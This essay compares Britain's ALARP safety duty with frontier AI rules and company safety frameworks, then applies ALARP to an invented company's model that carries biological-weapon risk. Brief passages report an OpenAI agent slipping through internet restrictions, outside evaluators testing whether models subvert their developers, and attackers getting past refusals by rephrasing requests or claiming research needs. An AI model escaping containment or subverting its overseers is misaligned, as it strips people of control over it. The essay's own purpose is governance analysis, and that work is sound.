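The code differs from ALARP mainly in what it requires once the risk is acceptable. Suppose a model's safeguards meet the developer's own criterion for acceptable risk, and a cheap extra check on new accounts would stop half of the remaining misuse. A British dutyholder would have to add the check, but the code requires it only if it is part of the current state of the art.

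Signatories to the code accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, interprets the code as requiring a safety framework that meets and exceeds best practice. The code is therefore stricter about methods than ONR, which does not normally ask for best practice. However, developers who use a better assessment method still don't have to reduce a risk they have already judged acceptable.

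The AI Act comes closer to ALARP in Article 9, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The wording doesn't mention cost, so read literally it is stricter than Asquith's test. These rules do not apply yet, and they cover particular uses of AI rather than frontier models as such.

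A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies in another adequate way, much as a British company that departs from an approved code of practice must. Meta declined to sign in 2025. But the Commission would still have to establish a breach before fining a company, whereas section 40 puts the burden on the accused.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of such a model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. ONR gives similar relief to operators who build a second reactor to an accepted design. But two reactors built from the same drawings are much more alike than two AI models, so an AI developer's evidence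 of similarity needs closer checking.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, require further safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an offshore operator, the provider does not need approval before it starts.

### California, New York and Illinois

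California's legislature came closer to a general duty in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is much narrower. An analysis for the California State Assembly described it as a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency to ensure safety.

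California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's criterion for societal risk also uses 50 deaths, but unlike SB 53, it sets a maximum frequency for such an event.

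The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards. According to the digest that CalMatters publishes, the framework must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer could comply with this requirement by describing an approach that adopts very little, so the standards have less force than good practice has in Britain.

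Under SB 53, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to follow its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that promised weekly tests could break the law by skipping one, but probably not if it had promised only "regular" tests. The ALARP duty does not have this effect, because a dutyholder's liability does not depend on what it promised. Other provisions of SB 53 could expose a weak framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists incident reports and whistleblower protections, and developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

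New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill, in 2025. It would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, signed in March 2026, follows California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

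The important difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the office has broad powers to make and enforce rules, and notes that the department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The office might therefore ask for more detailed reasoning than the Act does. It could also face a federal challenge, since a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

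Illinois added independent checking with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports no equivalent requirement in the California or New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a step from relying on documents that developers write to verifying them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

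An auditor of this kind could catch a failure like the Nimrod safety case, but would check only whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was sufficient. A developer with an undemanding framework could follow it and pass, even if several cheap improvements were available.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

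The companies that signed the White House AI accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), agreed to four layers of control: safeguards that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". This check is useful, and many industrial accidents happened because nobody had made it, but it leaves the company to decide what the controls are meant to achieve.

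The US AI accord sets no capability or risk thresholds and no rule about when to stop. It also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree standards and best practice. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

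These meetings could eventually produce something like relevant good practice, but no American regulator has HSE's job of deciding whether a common practice is good enough. The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 as version 3. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that version 3 drops this promise and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

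Version 3 still uses capability thresholds, but it adds regular risk reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards relate to each other, and assess the overall level of risk. It also adds a "roadmap" of planned safety improvements and provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances. The reports are closer to a British safety case than a list of test results would be, because they have to connect the safeguards to the harm, but they do not have to show that each rejected measure would have cost too much.

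The policy takes a competitor's position into account, which has no direct counterpart in the ALARP test. That test disregards even a company's own ability to pay. Anthropic's reason is partly about safety. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. This resembles the argument that a strict rule for a new plant can keep a more dangerous old one running. Even if Anthropic's argument is correct, it justifies only continuing to train models, and the developer could do that while adopting every safeguard that would not lose it the lead.

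### OpenAI's framework and its guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and the ability of AI to improve itself. It sets two capability thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". Before release, a model at the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

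According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so competition can affect this policy too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to meet the Californian and European rules, describing the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and saying that the company's internal practices went beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

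OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after it had paused training of its most capable models. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

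OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training cover training data, containment, monitoring and the investigation of incidents. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, training should pause automatically. These rules would make it harder to leave the safety case to a junior person, as the Nimrod team did.

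Mowshowitz thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He was uneasy about relying on a list of risks, since a list omits whatever its author did not think of. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Chemical companies similarly learn from near misses.

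OpenAI has since added outside assessors, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, as Mowshowitz described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

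This examination is more thorough than most COMAH operators receive, and testing specific claims suits a technology with no failure-rate data. Mowshowitz pointed out that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Under the published terms, the assessors can criticise OpenAI in public, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days later, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, with oversight by an internal group and a board committee.

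### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes the framework's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Before a model at a critical level goes on general release, the September 2025 version calls for a safety case showing that the risk is acceptable. Like the other companies, Google DeepMind sets the levels and decides what "acceptable" means itself.

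### The rules side by side

The table compares these rules with the British duty. "Cost" means an explicit test that weighs a safeguard's cost against its benefit.

| Rule | Threshold | Must do more once it is met? | Who must prove what | Independent assessment | Who can stop the activity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ALARP duty | Risk, set by the regulator | Yes, until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Dutyholder, that it could not reasonably do more | Regulator | Regulator or dutyholder | Weighed, with a bias towards safety |
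| EU AI Act and code | Mainly capability, set by the developer | No, but methods must often be state of the art | Developer justifies its criteria, Commission establishes a breach | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Commission or developer | No test |
| California and New York | Capability, set by the developer | No | State, that the developer broke the rules | Not required | Developer, with state penalties | No test |
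| Illinois | Set by the developer | No | State, that the developer broke the rules | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer, with state penalties | No test |
| White House accord | None | No | Nobody, in law | Outside auditor or evaluator | Developer | No test |
| Anthropic | Capability, with reports on overall risk | Planned improvements, no general duty | Company, in its risk reports | Some outside review | Developer | No test, but competitors' progress counts |
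| OpenAI | Capability | No general duty | Staff, to senior managers | Four assessors in a pilot | Developer | No test, but competitors' safeguards can count |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | No general duty | Staff, to internal councils | No fixed requirement | Developer | No test |

Developers consider cost when they choose their thresholds and safeguards, so the last column does not mean that cost has no influence. Unlike a British dutyholder, however, they do not have to defend how they weighed it against the reduction in risk.

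### The case for thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an early argument for rules of this kind in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He wrote that the study of AI risk was immature and might take decades to mature, so companies should adopt "if-then" commitments before anyone could fully justify them, and revise them as they learned more. These commitments specify what a developer will do if a model gains a certain capability. A developer can write one without estimating a probability or relying on an agreed body of good practice.

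Thresholds also help competitors trust one another. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They argued that without shared standards, a cautious developer loses ground to the others. They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The first condition for proceeding would be that people can still monitor the model. Rivals could compare perplexity much more easily than they could check whether each had done everything reasonable.

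A limit can also rule out trade-offs that involve harm to strangers. Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who objected that OpenAI seemed to assume that training must go ahead and then tried to minimise incidents. Heelan thought it should train only if it could guarantee that its models would not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would tolerate some damage if it were bounded and the company could pay for it, but considered unbounded damage a different matter. HSE makes a similar distinction with its intolerable region.

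Whether thresholds work depends on the measurements behind them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argued that companies had not rigorously justified the numbers in their thresholds, and that tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour could miss it. If tests miss a capability, the model goes without the safeguards meant for that capability. Perplexity may be easier to measure, but it describes general ability. A model is much more dangerous with access to the internet and other companies' computers, but that access does not change its perplexity.

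### The case for a continuing duty

The frontier AI industry has borrowed the safety case from British regulation without the operator's additional duty to show that no reasonable further measure remains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) took "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which compares AI safety cases with those in older safety-critical industries, defines a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context.

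HSE's reason for the extra step applies fairly strongly to AI. A threshold gives a developer no reason to improve a model that is just below it. Safeguards are also changing quickly, so a measure that was impossible when the company wrote its policy may be easy to adopt a few months later. A continuing duty covers such measures without anyone rewriting the rule. It also covers dangers that have little to do with a capability level. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI might have found the gap by asking what more it could do to contain its agents, although that is easier to claim in hindsight.

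An argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports continually reducing risk, though he was not proposing an ALARP duty. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small" but never zero. If so, a developer that stops at an acceptable level leaves avoidable risk in place. Mowshowitz agreed that careful operation solves most of the problems with today's systems, but did not accept that it would be enough for much more capable ones. If he is right, a duty to take every reasonable measure would also be insufficient unless it included a limit beyond which development had to stop.

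The duty would also be easy to evade without an outside judge. "Reasonably practicable" has meaning in Britain because inspectors can demand the list of rejected measures and courts can make the company prove it did enough. A developer applying the phrase to itself could judge any expensive safeguard unreasonable, and outsiders would find this harder to spot than a missed threshold. Inspectors would need to know which safeguards work and what they cost, but the companies hold most of the evidence.

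Thresholds and a continuing duty are compatible, and the British framework contains both. The European Commission already has much of what it would need for such a framework, because it receives a report on each model and can test the model itself. It could move the code closer to ALARP by requiring every report to list the safeguards the developer considered and rejected, and why. Developers could do that without estimating a probability, although some of their reasons would turn out to depend on one.

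## Working the steps through for a frontier AI model

Suppose a British company has trained a general-purpose model and plans to sell access to it next month. Its tests suggest that the model could give people with little scientific training more help towards making a biological weapon than they could get elsewhere. The company has added some safeguards and wants to demonstrate that the remaining risk is ALARP without claiming to know the probability of an attack.

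This example uses an invented company and assumes that section 3 of the 1974 Act covers a crime that a customer commits with the product. No court seems to have decided whether it does. The company could not argue that the danger was unforeseeable. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, AI systems already match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One recent model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

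### Listing the possible accidents

A COMAH operator starts with a list of major accidents. Feakins and colleagues separate the hazard from the event that turns it into harm. At a chemical works, chlorine is the hazard and a burst pipe is the event. For this company, the hazard is what the model can do, and the event is someone using its help to carry out an attack.

There is no consensus on which events belong on the list for frontier AI. Some definitions count only harms above thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under those definitions, a known fault in a model would become a hazard only once somebody expected it to cause that much damage. Developers agree more closely on biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, company frameworks mostly use slight variations on one threshold, which is whether a model significantly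 helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat.

That threshold has little bearing on trained scientists or organised groups. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, analysed only attacks by individuals and very small groups, and warned that other kinds of attack need separate analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 31% for its risk modelling, partly because the company's published account covered only one route to a biological attack and did not explain why one was enough. The invented company can avoid this fault without estimating a probability. It needs a list of the kinds of people who might misuse the model, a reason for each omission, and outside specialists who can add to the list.

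### How deep the assessment must go

HSE's screening method, now withdrawn, started from the largest number of people an accident could kill. A tank limits how much chlorine can escape, but an epidemic has no similar limit. Righetti estimated that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

British measures of individual and societal risk give very different answers for an event of this kind. Righetti estimated that if AI gained certain capabilities and nobody added safeguards, lone attackers would cause about 12,000 more deaths a year on average. Spread over 8 billion people, that is an added risk of death of about 1 in 700,000 a year for each person, near the bottom of HSE's tolerable region. But HSE's screening method for societal risk treated an accident as intolerable if its yearly frequency multiplied by its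 deaths exceeded 0.01. For 2.5 million deaths, the limit is 1 in 250 million a year. Righetti's estimate of the added risk is about 1 in 110 a year, more than two million times the limit.

HSE never proposed that limit for epidemics, and Righetti's estimate covers AI in general, not one company's model. The factor of two million is therefore no basis for a ban, but it puts the case at the demanding end, where HSE's COMAH rule calls for a full QRA and the offshore framework calls for conservative assumptions.

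### What the published estimates say

Researchers have tried to produce the numbers a QRA would need. Righetti multiplied six estimates: how many people have the relevant background, what share of them could make a dangerous virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. He drew on past attacks, interviews and surveys, but chose each figure by judgement. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records then reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

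A larger survey, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, used no common model. Researchers asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, whoever was responsible. The table shows the median answers, with 90% ranges in brackets where the source gives them.

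| Who made the estimate | Annual chance of an epidemic at present | Annual chance if AI gains certain capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, any human cause | 0.3% | 1.25% to 1.5%, depending on the capability |
| One researcher's model, lone attackers only | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of that model, lone attackers only | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

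The medians are close together, but the ranges are wide. Among Righetti's reviewers, the range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people capable of an attack, about a hundred for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths. On some inputs, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read his draft before they answered, so they may agree with him partly because they started from his figures. Righetti found the evidence weakest on how many people would try. If AI made an attack both easier and more tempting, expected deaths would rise far more than they would from either change alone.

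Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of attacks, but one related forecast has already proved wrong. Most participants in the larger survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Most forecasters have since slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They did so after seeing the results of a randomised laboratory trial in which some novices had help from mid-2025 models. Their answers also converged, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence came from the evidence. The trial is also more than a year old, and the invented company is about to release a newer model.

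The same approach is spreading to other harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model that estimates the damage from cyber attacks without AI and then adds the effect of AI through a network of linked probabilities, using language models to produce some of the values. These exercises have the form of a QRA, but most of their inputs are opinions, so the company cannot use them to claim that its risk is tolerable. It can still use them to find out which decisions would change if the true risk were a hundred times higher or lower.

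### Comparing the safeguards with good practice

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the biological safeguards developers have used: leaving sensitive data out of training, making models unlearn hazardous knowledge, restricting access, screening requests and outputs, and trying to lock a model's weights so that nobody can restore dangerous abilities through further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several large companies strengthened their filters in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

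There are also shared practices for testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists benchmark tests, red-teaming (in which testers try to obtain harmful help) and uplift studies (which measure how much better people do with a model than without it). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, has adopted the AEF-1 standard. Under this standard, it asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and another without safety filters to find out what an attacker could do after getting past them.

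None of this yet counts as relevant good practice, because no regulator has judged it sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) expressly makes no claim about the ideal combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure the safeguards' resilience. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is "no agreed way to judge" whether the safeguards are effective or how they compare between models. METR (2025) found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. METR has also published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the European code and partly on California's law, but said it did not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

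The published descriptions are often too general for a comparison anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) criticised Anthropic for stating its requirements for models that need its third level of safeguards as high-level outcomes, without measurable protocols. It also noted that OpenAI's framework gives only illustrative examples of safeguards. A COMAH operator can compare the height of its wall with the height in the guidance, but the invented company can establish only that it has a filter, as its competitors do, and not that the filter is good enough.

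Comparing the company's safeguards with its competitors' is still useful. If most competitors screen outputs and the company does not, it will struggle to explain why screening is not reasonably practicable. If it matches them, it has met a minimum that the industry set for itself, and the rest of the demonstration depends on further measures.

### Three further measures

The company considers three additions to its safeguards. It could limit the most sensitive biology functions to vetted users, pay outsiders to evaluate the model before release, or delay the release for a year.

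| Measure | What it would do | Main cost | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Remove the help from anonymous strangers | Checking applicants, lost sales | How many attackers would pass the checks or use someone else's account |
| Outside evaluation | Find weaknesses before attackers do | Fees, staff time | How many weaknesses the evaluators would miss |
| One-year delay | Give time to improve safeguards | Lost income | Whether better safeguards would be ready |

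Eliminating the hazard would mean retraining the model without the dangerous knowledge, an option that would have been far cheaper before training began. If the company starts its demonstration a month before release, it has already missed its best options for reducing the risk. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy and including little about earlier choices. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions throughout its design, not merely because it doesn't crash in tests.

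Engineers can judge some of the measures without estimating probabilities. An evaluation prevents nothing by itself, just as a gas detector can't stop a leak unless a valve closes, so the company should assess it together with a commitment to fix what the evaluators find. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often define the scope of such testing and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings. GovAI recommends access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight if the company relaxes restrictions for them. Vetting without that oversight might simply move the risk to a smaller, more skilled group.

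Delay would permanently lose the company some income, because a model loses value while competitors improve theirs, whereas an offshore operator that stops production for a month can sell the oil later. The company could count the lost income as a cost if it had evidence for the amount.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose the vetting scheme costs £20 million a year. With a value of £2 million for preventing a death and a proportion factor of 10, the break-even probability for an attack that kills 10,000 people is:

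£20 million / (10 × £2 million × 10,000) = 1 in 10,000 a year

The company can reject the scheme as too expensive only if it shows that the scheme would cut the yearly chance of such an attack by less than that. With HSE's current official value of £2,264,000, the figure becomes about 1 in 11,300. The last column of the table uses the rule of thumb that an accident-free record must cover about three times as many years as the break-even figure.

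| Deaths | Break-even at £2 million a death | Break-even at the official value | Accident-free years needed to show the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 57 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,300 | 34,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.13 million | 3.4 million |
| 2.5 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2.83 million | 8.5 million |

Capable general-purpose models have existed for only a few years, so no record is long enough to justify rejecting the scheme against any of the last three rows. The company would have to argue instead that the scheme does not work.

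The published estimates give the same answer. Preventing Righetti's 12,000 added deaths a year is worth £27 billion at the official value, or £272 billion after applying the factor of 10. A £20 million scheme is therefore justified if it removes one part in 13,600 of the added risk. Even if the added deaths were only 450 a year, the gap between the low ends of his reviewers' ranges, the scheme would need to remove only about one part in 510. Specialists who disagree about the risk by a factor of 25 or more would therefore agree that the scheme is justified, provided they thought it would remove at least that small share of the risk.

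Righetti's central and low estimates would lead to different conclusions about the delay. If it cost £5 billion, it would have to remove about 2% of the added risk on the central estimate and about half on the low one. The uncertainty therefore affects the conclusion for an expensive measure, though it did not for a cheap one. Both calculations also overstate the benefit of the company's measures, because they attribute all the added risk from AI to one company's model.

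### When the stakes have no limit

As the number of deaths rises, the break-even probability falls towards zero. If an event could kill all 8 billion people, a measure costing £20 million a year would break even at about 1 in 9 billion. A measure that cut the yearly chance of that event by 1 in 1,000 would justify spending about £180 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output.

At that point no cost is disproportionate, and the company must adopt every measure that might have some effect. When several measures pass the test, HSE requires the one that leaves the least risk. Not releasing the model leaves less risk than any safeguard, so on this reading the company must not release it. If the company treats that option as outside the test, the calculation doesn't help it choose between vetting, evaluation, delay and every other measure, because they all pass.

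Feakins and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They write that the severity of an existential catastrophe "would appear to be infinite" in an ordinary risk assessment, so even a negligible chance of one would dominate the assessment, and they propose ALARP as the solution. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to that benefit. ALARP therefore solves the problem only if somebody has already put a limit on the harm. Treating the test as a matter of judgement does not help, because Asquith's scale also requires the risk to be insignificant beside the sacrifice.

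Ordinary industrial plants rarely have this problem, because there is a physical limit to how many people they can kill. A developer could try to establish a similar limit for its model.

The company could use a credible worst case instead of the worst imaginable one, as HSE does with uncertain hazards. This would make the arithmetic possible, but the decision would then depend on which scenario it chose. Righetti's central estimate of deaths rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, with an upper value of 100 million, if AI can also help to discover new viruses. If the company left that possibility out, it would have to explain why.

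Alternatively, someone could first set a fixed limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how frontier AI could have an upper limit with an ALARP region beneath it, as in HSE's tolerability framework. This separates deciding whether to stop from deciding how much to spend on reducing risk, which the formula cannot do. But it requires a risk estimate to compare with the limit, and on the published estimates the company's risk could be above or below most limits anyone might choose.

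The company can still rank its measures. When two measures act on the same event, it can compare them by cost and relative effect alone, because the number of deaths and the value of each life cancel out. Suppose specialists think that vetting would stop a third of attacks for £20 million and that evaluation with repairs would stop a tenth for £5 million. Evaluation removes 2% of the risk for each million pounds, and vetting about 1.7%, so a company that could afford only one at first should start with evaluation. The ranking is the same whether an attack would kill ten thousand people or everyone. The company does need to estimate how well each measure works, but those estimates are easier to test than estimates of how often attacks happen. It cannot use the ranking to decide when it has done enough.

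### Users and competitors

HSE's policy for major hazards weighs the company's "net sacrifice" against the harm avoided. If a vaccine researcher fails the vetting process, the company may therefore count the lost subscription, but not the loss of a vaccine the researcher might have developed. This omission is serious because some of the capabilities that attackers could misuse are also useful for medical research, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

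The company might try to count the loss as a new risk by arguing that blocking medical research will lead to deaths. HSE accepts such arguments in principle, but the number of lives a blocked request would have saved is at least as uncertain as the number of deaths it might have caused. GovAI suggests that companies report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, which would provide a measurable substitute. An assessor could use this rate to choose between two equally protective filters, but not to decide how much lost science a safer filter is worth.

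Competitors raise a harder problem, because an attacker whom one developer turns away can try another. By contrast, a company's blast wall is no less useful when a neighbouring chemical works is badly run. Most AI tools built specifically for biology are open-weight, so anyone can download them. If five companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that a safeguard on its own model alone would prevent few attacks. All five could then reject a safeguard that would work well if they all adopted it. To exclude this argument, a regulator would have to judge each safeguard as though comparable developers had it too, but no rule requires this.

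The calculation also leaves out the political effects of an attack, such as a public inquiry or a loss of confidence in the regulator. HSE classes these as wider societal concern, not societal risk, and HSE (2025) allows only societal risk into the demonstration for a particular case. The government has to consider wider societal concern when it designs the rules.

### Adversaries and ageing practice

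Unlike a petrol tank, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the safeguards. This undermines the statistical testing that ONR accepts for software, because nobody can draw a random sample of requests from people who change their approach whenever it fails.

An assessor can learn little from a model's refusal rate without knowing what happens after a refusal. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting an answer after about 35 attempts and a 90% chance after 114. Real attempts are not independent, since some wordings may work every time and attackers share them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions that people can bypass many safeguards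 by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. However, getting one answer does not give an attacker a weapon, and a company that closes an account after a few suspicious requests can prevent the remaining attempts.

Safeguards for AI models also go out of date quickly because the models change within months, whereas British fuel depots waited four years after Buncefield for full standards. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that weak evaluations and poor data make it harder to design safeguards that stay valid as capabilities grow, although many were confident that worthwhile risk reduction was already possible.

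The company can compensate by treating its demonstration as temporary. GovAI recommends that developers explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings, and how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker. The company could write down which events would reopen the case, such as a published method of bypassing its filter or a test result above a stated level. Unlike the operator of a chemical plant, it can change or withdraw a model on its own servers for every customer at once. It would lose that ability if it published the model's weights, so it should justify that decision separately.

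### Confidence without numbers

An assessor must then decide how confident to be in the whole argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) worked through an argument that a model could not help with cyber attacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but the attempt exposed weaknesses they could correct. They also proposed a way for developers to decide which "defeaters" (reasons the argument might be wrong) to investigate first.

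To make the probabilities easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues used language models instead of a panel of experts. Each model gave an estimate, then revised it after seeing the others' estimates. As with the Dutch manual for chemical plants, this should make results more consistent between assessors but not necessarily more accurate. Language models trained on similar text might make similar errors.

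Barrett and colleagues' example is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing. The invented company could not use it directly, because its own tests suggest that its model can. The company needs to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, and that argument has more defeaters. An assessor could ask what would happen if an attacker shared a successful wording, stole a vetted user's password or combined the model with an unguarded one, and could judge the answers without a percentage.

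Feakins and colleagues suggest other tools from older industries. A hazard log would record each hazard and the action needed to control it. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which many British military aircraft programmes use, would link each claim to the arguments and evidence that support it. They criticise an earlier AI safety case for attaching test results to a claim without an argument to connect them. A result such as "98% refused" supports a claim of safety only when combined with an argument about what attackers will do next.

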